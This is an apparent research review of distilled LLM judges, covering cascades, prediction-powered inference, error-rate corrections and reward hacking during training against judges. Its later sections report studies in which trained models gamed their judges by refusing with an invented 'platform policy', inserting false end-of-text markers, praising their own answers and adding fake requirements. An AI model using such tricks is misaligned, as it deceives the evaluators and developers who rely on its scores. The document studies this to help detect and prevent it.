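The case that cascades save money is much stronger. With JEV as the cheap judge, a cascade tuned to match the best flash-tier judge cost less than half as much as that judge on seven of the nine panels. On six of those seven, the cascade was 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate on new items. When the flash-tier judges graded the whole rubric in one call, which made them cheaper to run, cascades cost less than half as much on only four panels.

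The study doesn't measure how a judge and its own teacher would perform as a cascade, because neither cheap judge is a distilled copy of its fallbacks. JEV's training data is secret. The Decider learned partly from labels by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same model family as one of the fallbacks, but about 85% of its training examples came from existing datasets. A judge trained entirely on its fallback's verdicts would probably share even more of that fallback's errors, so the cascade would have less room to improve accuracy.

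Li and colleagues' cascade beat GPT-6 by 1.3 points on RewardBench, but it scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro alone on the same 1,500 pairs (93.8% against 94.3%). Faulty labels may have helped the cascade beat GPT-6. A reviewer who didn't know the labels or verdicts rechecked 29 RewardBench pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on five. Both studies therefore support using a cascade to get close to a good judge's accuracy for less money.

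### Comparing models with a cascade

A cascade can distort a comparison between models even if most of its verdicts are right, because it may defer a larger share of one model's answers than another's. The distilled judge is likely to be less confident about answers from a new model whose style it hasn't seen, so the large judge will grade more of them.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but the large judge passes deferred answers 10 percentage points more often than the distilled judge would. If the cascade defers 20% of the old model's answers and 60% of the new one's, the old model's pass rate rises by two points and the new one's by six. The new model appears four points better only because the more lenient judge graded more of its answers. Developers can check for this bias by reporting each model's deferral rate and having the large judge regrade a random sample of every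 model's answers.

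## How can both judges' verdicts be combined into one estimate?

A cascade gives a biased average because it doesn't correct any errors in the distilled judge's confident verdicts. A team that needs only an average, such as a model's pass rate, can instead correct the distilled judge's average with prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2023.

### Correcting with a random sample

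Let D be the distilled judge's verdict on an item and L the large judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The distilled judge grades every item, and the large judge regrades a random sample:

estimate = mean of D over all items + mean of (L − D) over the sample

Suppose the distilled judge passes 7,200 of 10,000 answers. The large judge regrades 1,000 of them, passing 40 that the distilled judge failed and failing 60 that it passed. The mean of L − D is (40 − 60)/1,000 = −0.02, so the estimated pass rate is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, or 70%.

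The estimate is unbiased, which means that over many random samples it would average out to the large judge's true pass rate. The sample is random, so the mean of D in the sample is, on average, the same as the mean of D over all items. The two cancel, leaving the mean of L:

E[estimate] = E[D] + E[L] − E[D] = E[L]

This holds no matter how poor the distilled judge is, but a poor judge makes the estimate less precise because L − D varies more from item to item.

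A refinement called power tuning multiplies D by a weight, λ, in both places it appears. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 removes the distilled judge, leaving the average of the large judge's verdicts on the sample. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so developers can choose the value that makes it most precise.

### How much should the large judge regrade?

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to split a fixed budget between a cheap grader and an expensive one. If the distilled judge grades T items and the large judge regrades a share r of them, the expected squared error of the estimate is:

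[V + d(1/r − 1)] / T

V is the variance of the large judge's verdicts, which is 0.21 if it passes 70% of answers (0.7 × 0.3). For pass-or-fail verdicts, d is the share of items on which the judges disagree. V/T is the error that would remain if the large judge graded all T items, and the rest comes from regrading only some of them. A lower r increases the second part but leaves money to grade more items. The best balance is:

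r = √[(cost of distilled judge / cost of large judge) × d / (V − d)]

Take LinkedIn's cost ratio of 1 to 92, a pass rate of 70% and the 9.5% disagreement between How2Judge and GPT-5. The best rate is then √[(1/92) × 0.095/0.115], or about 9.5%. (That it equals the disagreement rate is a coincidence.) With a budget that would buy 1,000 grades from the large judge, the team gets:

| | Large judge only | Both judges |
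|---|---|---|
| Items the distilled judge grades | 0 | 9,467 |
| Items the large judge grades | 1,000 | 897 |
| Standard error of the pass rate | 1.45 points | 1.09 points |

The squared error falls by 44%, and its square root, the standard error, falls by 25%. The team could therefore match the precision of the large judge alone for 56% of the money. This saving is useful but much smaller than the 92-fold price difference between the two judges, because most of the budget still goes to the large one.

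The exact regrading rate matters little. Regrading 5% or 20% of items would still cut the squared error by more than 40%, so a rough guess at d is enough for planning.

When d is close to or above V, the formula no longer applies and the large judge should grade everything. At a cost ratio of 92, this threshold is about 21% disagreement between the judges if the pass rate is 70%, but only 4.7% if the pass rate is 95%. At the higher pass rate, a distilled judge with 95% fidelity would save nothing, because its verdicts would predict the large judge's no better than assuming that every answer is equally likely to pass. Power tuning can recover only a little benefit in such cases.

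### Regrading hard items more often

The large judge's grades are more useful on items where the distilled judge is likely to be wrong. In the active version of the method, the large judge regrades each item with a probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the two judges' grades. It always regrades items whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

To keep the estimate unbiased, the team divides each measured difference by that item's probability of selection. A difference found on an item with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times, because the item represents itself and about 19 similar unchecked items. Unlike in a cascade, even the most confident verdicts have some chance of being checked.

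If the judges disagree on 1% of easy items and 18% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, the average disagreement rate is still 9.5%. At the same costs as before, the best plan is to regrade about 3% of the easy items and 13% of the hard ones, which reduces the squared error by 58% instead of 44%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both versions on a distilled judge and the large judge it was distilled from. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The large judge's verdict was the majority verdict from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, five with the answers in each order. The distilled judge was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on comparisons between other chatbots.

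The active version brought the typical error down to five points at about 40% of the cost of using the large judge alone. Five points is a coarse target that the large judge could reach with 100 grades or fewer, but the savings grew as the researchers required more precision. These results used settings borrowed from comparisons between other models. The improvement was smaller when the researchers instead chose the settings by having the large judge grade the first 200 items.

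Actively choosing hard items to regrade was only slightly better than regrading at a fixed rate on the full set of chatbot comparisons, a question-answering dataset, and ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs. The cheap grader's uncertainty scores didn't vary enough, or weren't accurate enough, to show where the errors were. The advantage was clearer when the researchers kept only the chatbot comparisons in the lowest and highest quarters of uncertainty.

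On Seahorse, a dataset of human-rated summaries, the distilled judge was so inaccurate that both versions gained little. Even knowing exactly where it erred wouldn't have helped much.

When the distilled judge is confidently wrong, its errors are unlikely to be selected, so most samples miss them, and the few that are selected count heavily. The estimate is still unbiased but can vary widely from one sample to the next. A fixed sampling rate is safer until the team has checked that low confidence goes with more errors.

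### Adding human labels

The corrections described so far move the distilled judge's average towards the large judge's, which may differ from the average people would give. If GPT-5 passes 75% of answers and people would pass 70%, the estimate approaches 75%, and a bigger budget only narrows the margin of error around that figure. GPT-5 disagreed with the annotators on 17% of the how-to instructions, so its pass rate on them could in principle be off by as much as 17 points.

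The same correction can be applied a second time, with people as the trusted graders. If H is the human verdict, the estimate becomes:

mean of D + mean of (L − D) + mean of (H − L)

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this three-layer estimator with a weight on each judge. Each mean comes from its own random sample of the same material. On average, the D terms and the L terms each cancel out, leaving the human pass rate. If the samples are independent, the squared standard errors of the means add up.

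Suppose the distilled judge grades 100,000 answers, the large judge regrades 5,000 and people label 300, with disagreement rates of 9.5% and 17%. The distilled judge passes 70%, and the disagreements in each direction roughly cancel:

| Layer | Items | Variance per item | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled judge's average | 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.4% |
| Large minus distilled | 5,000 | 0.095 | 3.2% |
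| Human minus large | 300 | 0.17 | 96.4% |

The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the 95% margin of error is nearly five points. Almost all of this error comes from the human labels. Having the large judge grade all 100,000 answers would barely reduce it, while quadrupling the human labels to 1,200 would cut the standard error to about 1.3 points.

If the team averaged the 300 human labels and ignored both judges, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Adding more than 100,000 automatic verdicts improves the estimate only as much as about 57 extra human labels would. Choosing the best weights raises that to about 158, because a judge that disagrees with people on 17% of items should get less than full weight.

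Human labels also account for most of the cost. At the prices Chang and colleagues paid, 300 labels would cost $5,400, and 5,000 grades from GPT-5 would cost about $11. Regrading too few items with the large judge would therefore save little money and could make the estimate worse.

In *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents understand procedures, another 8-billion-parameter judge distilled from GPT-5 matched GPT-5 on 92% of items, and GPT-5 matched people on 85.5%. With those rates and the same sample sizes, the standard error would be 2.2 points. A better pair of judges helps, but the number of human labels still limits the precision.

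Developers can calculate the sample sizes instead of guessing them. Cowen-Breen and colleagues compute the best split of a budget from each grader's cost and the correlations between the graders' verdicts, which they estimate from a small set of items that every grader has labeled. In their experiments, the method used mostly cheap judges when the budget was small and added expensive ones as the budget grew.

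In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) decide for each item which judges to run and whether to buy a trusted label. In one test, they paired a 30-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one to check summaries of hospital records. Across their tests, the gains over using a single judge varied with the costs, the budget and the pattern of errors.

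### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any correction of this kind can achieve. They measure savings with a sample efficiency factor. A factor of 1.5 means that 100 human labels, combined with unlimited free verdicts from a judge, are as informative as 150 human labels alone. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor can't exceed:

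1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the verdicts.

The researchers then show that ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most two, when the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge marks 90% of its answers correctly, no correction can save more than half the human labels.

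This is because a strong model makes few errors, and a judge of similar ability makes about as many mistakes in marking as the model does in answering. The factor is only about 1.25 if the judge's mistakes are split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails, and 1.8 if they are all wrong fails.

In the three-layer example, GPT-5's agreement with people (83%) is higher than the pass rate (70%), so the limit of two doesn't automatically apply. The correlation still limits the factor to about 1.55, so the 300 human labels could never be worth more than about 465 labels, however many answers the two judges graded.

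Experiments gave similar results. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The factor stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently raised the factor, but not above two when the evaluated model was as good as the judge.

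If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example because the prompt includes a reference answer, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialized judge. Distillation alone is unlikely to raise the limit, because a distilled judge usually agrees with people slightly less than the large judge it was distilled from.

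The limit applies to human labels. When the large judge is the trusted grader instead, the same formula uses the correlation between the two judges, which distillation is meant to raise. In the example with 9.5% disagreement, the factor could reach about 2.5.

### Correcting with measured error rates

Prediction-powered inference takes its correction from a sample of the material being graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction that can reuse old human labels. It relies on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

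true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

How2Judge passed 81.4% of the instructions that people passed and failed 79.6% of those that people failed. If it passes 70% of a new model's instructions, the corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.796 − 1) / (0.814 + 0.796 − 1), or 81%.

The correction is this large even though How2Judge's overall pass rate on the test set was almost exactly right. The annotators had passed about half of that set, and this judge's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel only when the true pass rate is near 52%. At higher rates, wrong fails outnumber wrong passes because there are more good answers to fail and fewer bad ones to pass. If its error rates stay the same, How2Judge would pass only about 75% of a model's answers when people would pass 90%.

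Reusing the test set for prediction-powered inference would be a mistake here. As Lee and colleagues show, that method needs a labeled sample on which the judge's average error is the same as on the new material. The average difference between How2Judge and the annotators on the test set was about half a point, so the estimate would barely move from 70%. Lee and colleagues' method can be used even if the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

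Because the two error rates come from only 200 labeled items, the 81% estimate has a standard error of about 5.3 points, however many new answers How2Judge grades. Labeling 200 of the new answers by hand would give a standard error of 2.8 points. Reusing old labels costs nothing, but a team that is going to pay for 200 new ones would get a more precise estimate by averaging them directly.

Lee and colleagues find that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to do better than human labels alone. If both are 90%, it does better only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under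 which estimators like prediction-powered inference are strictly more precise than this correction.

### When error rates differ between models

A team comparing several models can use one set of measured error rates for all of them only if the judge makes each kind of error equally often on each model's answers. A distilled judge's error rates may differ between models, for instance if it favors the style of models trained on its large judge's answers.

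Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them worse. Suppose people would pass 60% of the answers from each model. How2Judge has its usual error rates on model A, but it passes 30% of model B's bad answers instead of 20.4%. It would then pass 57% of A's answers and 60.8% of B's, giving B a false lead of 3.8 points. Correcting both scores with A's error rates divides that lead by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.61 here. The corrected scores are 60% and 66.3%, so B's false lead grows to 6.3 points.

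That divisor is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, so the weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies a mismatch. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how bad this can get with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points:

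| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a 33-point deficit (95% confidence interval −49 to −19). Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the deficit was 21.8 points. Labeling each model's answers separately got the direction right but overstated the lead by about ten points.

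Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A clear difference rules out shared error rates. Shared rates can still mislead when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, but correcting with shared rates still produced a false lead for Qwen.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. Collecting some human labels for each group is still the most direct way to find out whether the rates differ.

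Each model still needs labels, even when the judge has high agreement with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement on every model can still misestimate each model's score by ten points in either direction. Without a correction, only a gap of more than 20 points would guarantee that two models are ranked correctly.

For a benchmark of 12 models, 300 human labels per model would cost $64,800 at Chang and colleagues' prices. Having GPT-5 regrade 1,000 answers from each model would cost about $26. Regrading would remove any favoritism the distilled judge added, but not GPT-5's own. A team with a limited budget could therefore use the large judge on every model and save human labels for the few models whose ranking matters most.

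## What happens when a model is trained to please the distilled judge?

Statistical correction applies to a fixed set of answers. When developers use a judge's verdicts as a training reward, the verdicts change the answers, and the model in training can drift toward whatever the judge overrates. A distilled judge is a natural choice here because one training run can need more than a million grades, but a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be a poor source of reward.

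### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a judge grades 95% of ordinary answers correctly but always passes one rare kind of bad answer, which makes up one in a thousand of the model's answers. A test set of 200 answers would probably contain none of this kind. A model that writes 1,000 answers per step would produce about one per step, and each would earn full marks, so this kind of answer would become more common. If it eventually makes up 80% of the model's output, the judge's accuracy falls to 19%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

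*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and random noise. A model can learn to exploit bias because the same trick raises its score every time, but it can't learn to exploit noise that differs from one grading to the next. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score this way instead of getting better at the task. Distilled judges are vulnerable to reward hacking because they tend to keep the large judge's systematic errors.

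A large judge kept out of training can grade a few hundred of the model's answers at regular intervals. If its scores fall while the distilled judge's scores rise, the model is probably exploiting the distilled judge.

### The 2022 experiment with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

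They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, leaves the model unchanged, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers fitted a curve to each:

best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, a measure of how far the answers have moved. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

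Among the small reward models, the larger ones had a lower β, so the gold score took longer to fall. More training data also helped. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the best trade-off.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the small model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the small model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the small model's scores can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, then 80% of any rise in the score is real on average, so the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the small model's score.

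In this experiment, quality means the gold model's score. The design can therefore measure how far the small model departs from the large one, but it can't detect a mistake they share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold labels differ from what people want.

### Judges distilled from gpt-oss-120b

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeats the design with current language-model judges. The large judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning the researchers could read. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

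The researchers trained non-reasoning judges to give only a score, and reasoning judges, of up to 8 billion parameters, to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its score. They then gave the reasoning judges some reinforcement learning, which mainly cut malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B were then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b graded their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

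Most of the models trained against non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually dropped. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Penalties for moving away from the original model, tried at four strengths, didn't prevent it either.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' fidelity, given here as Krippendorff's alpha with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test items, didn't predict which would happen:

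| Distilled judge | Alpha with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's grades for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric from gpt-oss-120b for each prompt | 0.897 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 0.851 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 0.860 | Similar reward hacking |
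| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |

Training a model against the judge with the highest alpha in the table led to reward hacking. The two 4-billion-parameter judges had almost the same alpha, but only the one that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to high scores. A developer who chose a reward judge by its fidelity on ordinary answers could easily have picked one that failed.

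The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained further 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. The judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe hacking than the one that averaged 200. On average, neither produced models that scored as well as those trained with the full-length judge, which averaged 982 tokens. The need for long reasoning removes much of the compute advantage of a small judge, since running the reasoning judge took as many processors as training the model.

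### What the highest-scoring models had learned to write

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models trained with reasoning judges had learned to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b by deceiving it rather than by writing better answers.

One prompt was to write at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused, citing a "platform policy" that forbids writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about habits. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and gave the answer a 9. Llama used the same strategy in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

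The judge's instructions already said to look for answers crafted to win a high score and treat them as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. On its creative-writing part, this version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 79.8% for o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the Llama model scored only 39.1%.

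A second version of Llama, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3. It inserted false end-of-text markers, praised its own answer, and added requirements to the user's request that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and mark down the other answer for missing them.

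The results fit the idea that the distilled judges learned gpt-oss-120b's weakness along with its reasoning. Models trained against judges that had copied the reasoning found a trick that gpt-oss-120b accepted, but it rejected the tricks that models found against the other judges. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4.1's errors suggest that the weakness is not confined to gpt-oss-120b and the judges distilled from it. But GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, and the published Arena-Hard scores for these models don't include a judge from another company.

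### Does a more capable judge help?

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the speed and extent of hacking depend on the judge's ability or on the gap between the judge's ability and that of the model in training. The judges were ordinary models that had not been trained as judges, so the results apply only indirectly to distilled judges.

Wang used grade-school math problems because their known answers make it possible to measure quality without a second judge. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. It was asked whether the final answer was right, and the reward was based on how strongly it favored "yes" over "no".

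The table shows six of the pairings and a control in which the reward came from the correct answers. Each figure gives the value before training and after 150 steps, on 200 held-out problems:

| Model in training | Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
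| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 0.5B | None (correct answers as reward) | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5B | None (correct answers as reward) | 61% → 65% | – |

Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings, while the judge accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. This differs from the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which real quality improves before it declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher reward means lower true quality, and several of Wang's pairings reached that stage with hardly any improvement first.

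In the control, training on correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so using the judges as the reward had prevented a real gain. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved in 150 steps whatever the reward.

The better a judge could tell right from wrong answers before training, the less hacking occurred (correlation −0.69). The gap between judge and model had a weaker correlation with the extent of hacking (−0.30). In a comparison that Wang planned in advance, the model fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner in the pairing with the larger gap. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

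A judge's size alone didn't keep it from accepting wrong answers. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 47% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge accepted 89%.

The wrong answers looked ordinary, so a person skimming the outputs for strange text, such as invented policies, would miss them. One that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted worked through a problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

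Training a judge might make it easier to exploit. Wang cites work by Yuzhen Huang and others (2026) in which training led models to exploit even the more accurate mathematics graders, especially fine-tuned graders.

### How2Judge as a reward

Chang and colleagues had a much better result with How2Judge, which they had distilled from GPT-5. They trained three models for 1,000 steps on up to 100,000 how-to goals chosen to have little overlap with their test. How2Judge's pass-or-fail verdict was one part of the reward. The other parts checked that the steps were numbered correctly and that the instructions were about as long as the reference. The table shows the pass rate on their benchmark before and after training:

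| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% → 43.5% | 27.1% → 36.3% | 15.7% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% → 48.6% | 32.6% → 41.4% | 20.1% → 28.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3% → 37.9% | 20.6% → 31.7% | 13.5% → 20.3% |
| Average gain | 11.3 points | 9.7 points | 8.0 points |

The average gain shrinks as the judge becomes less closely related to How2Judge, as would happen if training had exploited How2Judge and GPT-5 to some extent. But Gemini is also much stricter and passed far fewer answers before training. Its pass rates rose by between 40% and 59% in relative terms, compared with between 26% and 44% for How2Judge. The table is good evidence that most of the improvement also appears when an unrelated judge grades the answers.

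The length reward was essential. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote instructions 53% longer than the references and passed How2Judge's test 67.0% of the time, about the same as GPT-5's own instructions (68.0%). With it, the model's instructions matched the references in length and passed 48.6% of the time. How2Judge's bias toward length was visible before any training. Instructions that were longer relative to the reference were more likely to pass, and in early tests, padding a procedure without intentionally adding information could raise its score. Because Chang and colleagues knew about this bias, they could use a simple rule to stop the model from exploiting it. They could not have written such a rule for a bias they didn't know about.

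The three models were also tested on 12 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, code and chat, and their average scores changed by +0.5, +0.1 and +1.1 points. These results rule out broad damage to the models but are only weak evidence of whether the instructions got better. Other judge models, not people, checked the gain itself, and they all compared the instructions with the same references. The most useful addition would be a few hundred human grades of instructions from before and after training.

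Several differences may explain why How2Judge held up better than the judges distilled from gpt-oss-120b. It checks each answer for specific failures and compares it with a reference, so it would be unlikely to pass a refusal or an invented policy. The models trained against it also wrote far fewer answers. They wrote eight answers for each of four prompts in a batch, or about 32,000 in total if each of the 1,000 steps used one batch. The gpt-oss-120b study used batches of 1,024, so a model had written more than 700,000 answers by the time its scores began to climb quickly. How2Judge might also have failed if training had continued that long.

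### Which judge to train with and which to hold back

The distilled judge can supply the reward. The large judge should stay out of training and periodically grade a sample of the model's answers, but its grades are more trustworthy as a warning than as reassurance. If they fall while the distilled judge's grades rise, developers should stop training or return to an earlier version of the model. If both rise, the model may be improving, or it may have learned to exploit errors that both judges make. GPT-5, for example, shares most of How2Judge's known errors.

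Developers therefore also need a held-back judge that supplied no training labels, preferably one from another company. Wang's results suggest this helps. Wrong answers that fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled a Llama judge, but much less.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how to run this check during training. They trained models to satisfy medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the score Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, Claude's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

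Yang and colleagues look at whether the two scores diverge rather than at the size of the gap between them. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter, but constant strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. They also found a partial remedy, which was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step so that no single trick always worked. This raised the science scores that Claude gave the same model late in training by six to seven points.

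The held-back judge may also need different instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong training judge, using a held-back panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the criteria they credited. On medical questions with the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

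The stronger judge seemed to solve much of the problem only when the panel graded answers with the rubric. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to penalties for errors or unwanted content. A held-back judge that uses the training rubric can't reveal this kind of failure.

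All these held-back judges are language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that they may share errors with the training judge. People should therefore read and grade some of the trained model's answers, checking the facts and arithmetic as well as the style. If developers add the held-back grades to the reward, or keep adjusting the training until those grades improve, they will need a different judge for the final test.

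## How should a pair of judges be checked once it is in use?

Tests done before launch can't show how a pair of judges will perform months later, because the material, the rubric or the large judge may change. Many teams begin by having people review the items on which the judges disagree, which is the check that takes the least work.

### Reviewing disagreements

Zhang used this check in the parallel-physics study, which asked models to work out the laws of imaginary or outdated physical worlds. In each world, the study's Claude and GPT judges disagreed often enough to trigger a human audit, so a person settled every disputed verdict. In the first audited round for each world, the main disputes went as follows:

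| Physical world | Disputed verdicts | Claude judge right | GPT judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's physics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force produces speed, not acceleration | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Everything decays by 1% a second | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Which judge was more reliable depended on the task, so a team that picked its judge from one round could have picked the worse one for the next. If the judges were equally reliable, splits as uneven as 14–3 and 10–2 would each occur less than 5% of the time. The 12–6 split could easily be due to chance.

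The audit also found errors in the decay round, where the judges had to check answers against a list of more than 20 banned terms. The GPT judge sometimes reported banned words that were not in the answer, or flagged words that were not on the list. Of its 18 disputed verdicts, 16 had one of these errors. A team that found this could use ordinary code for the word check instead.

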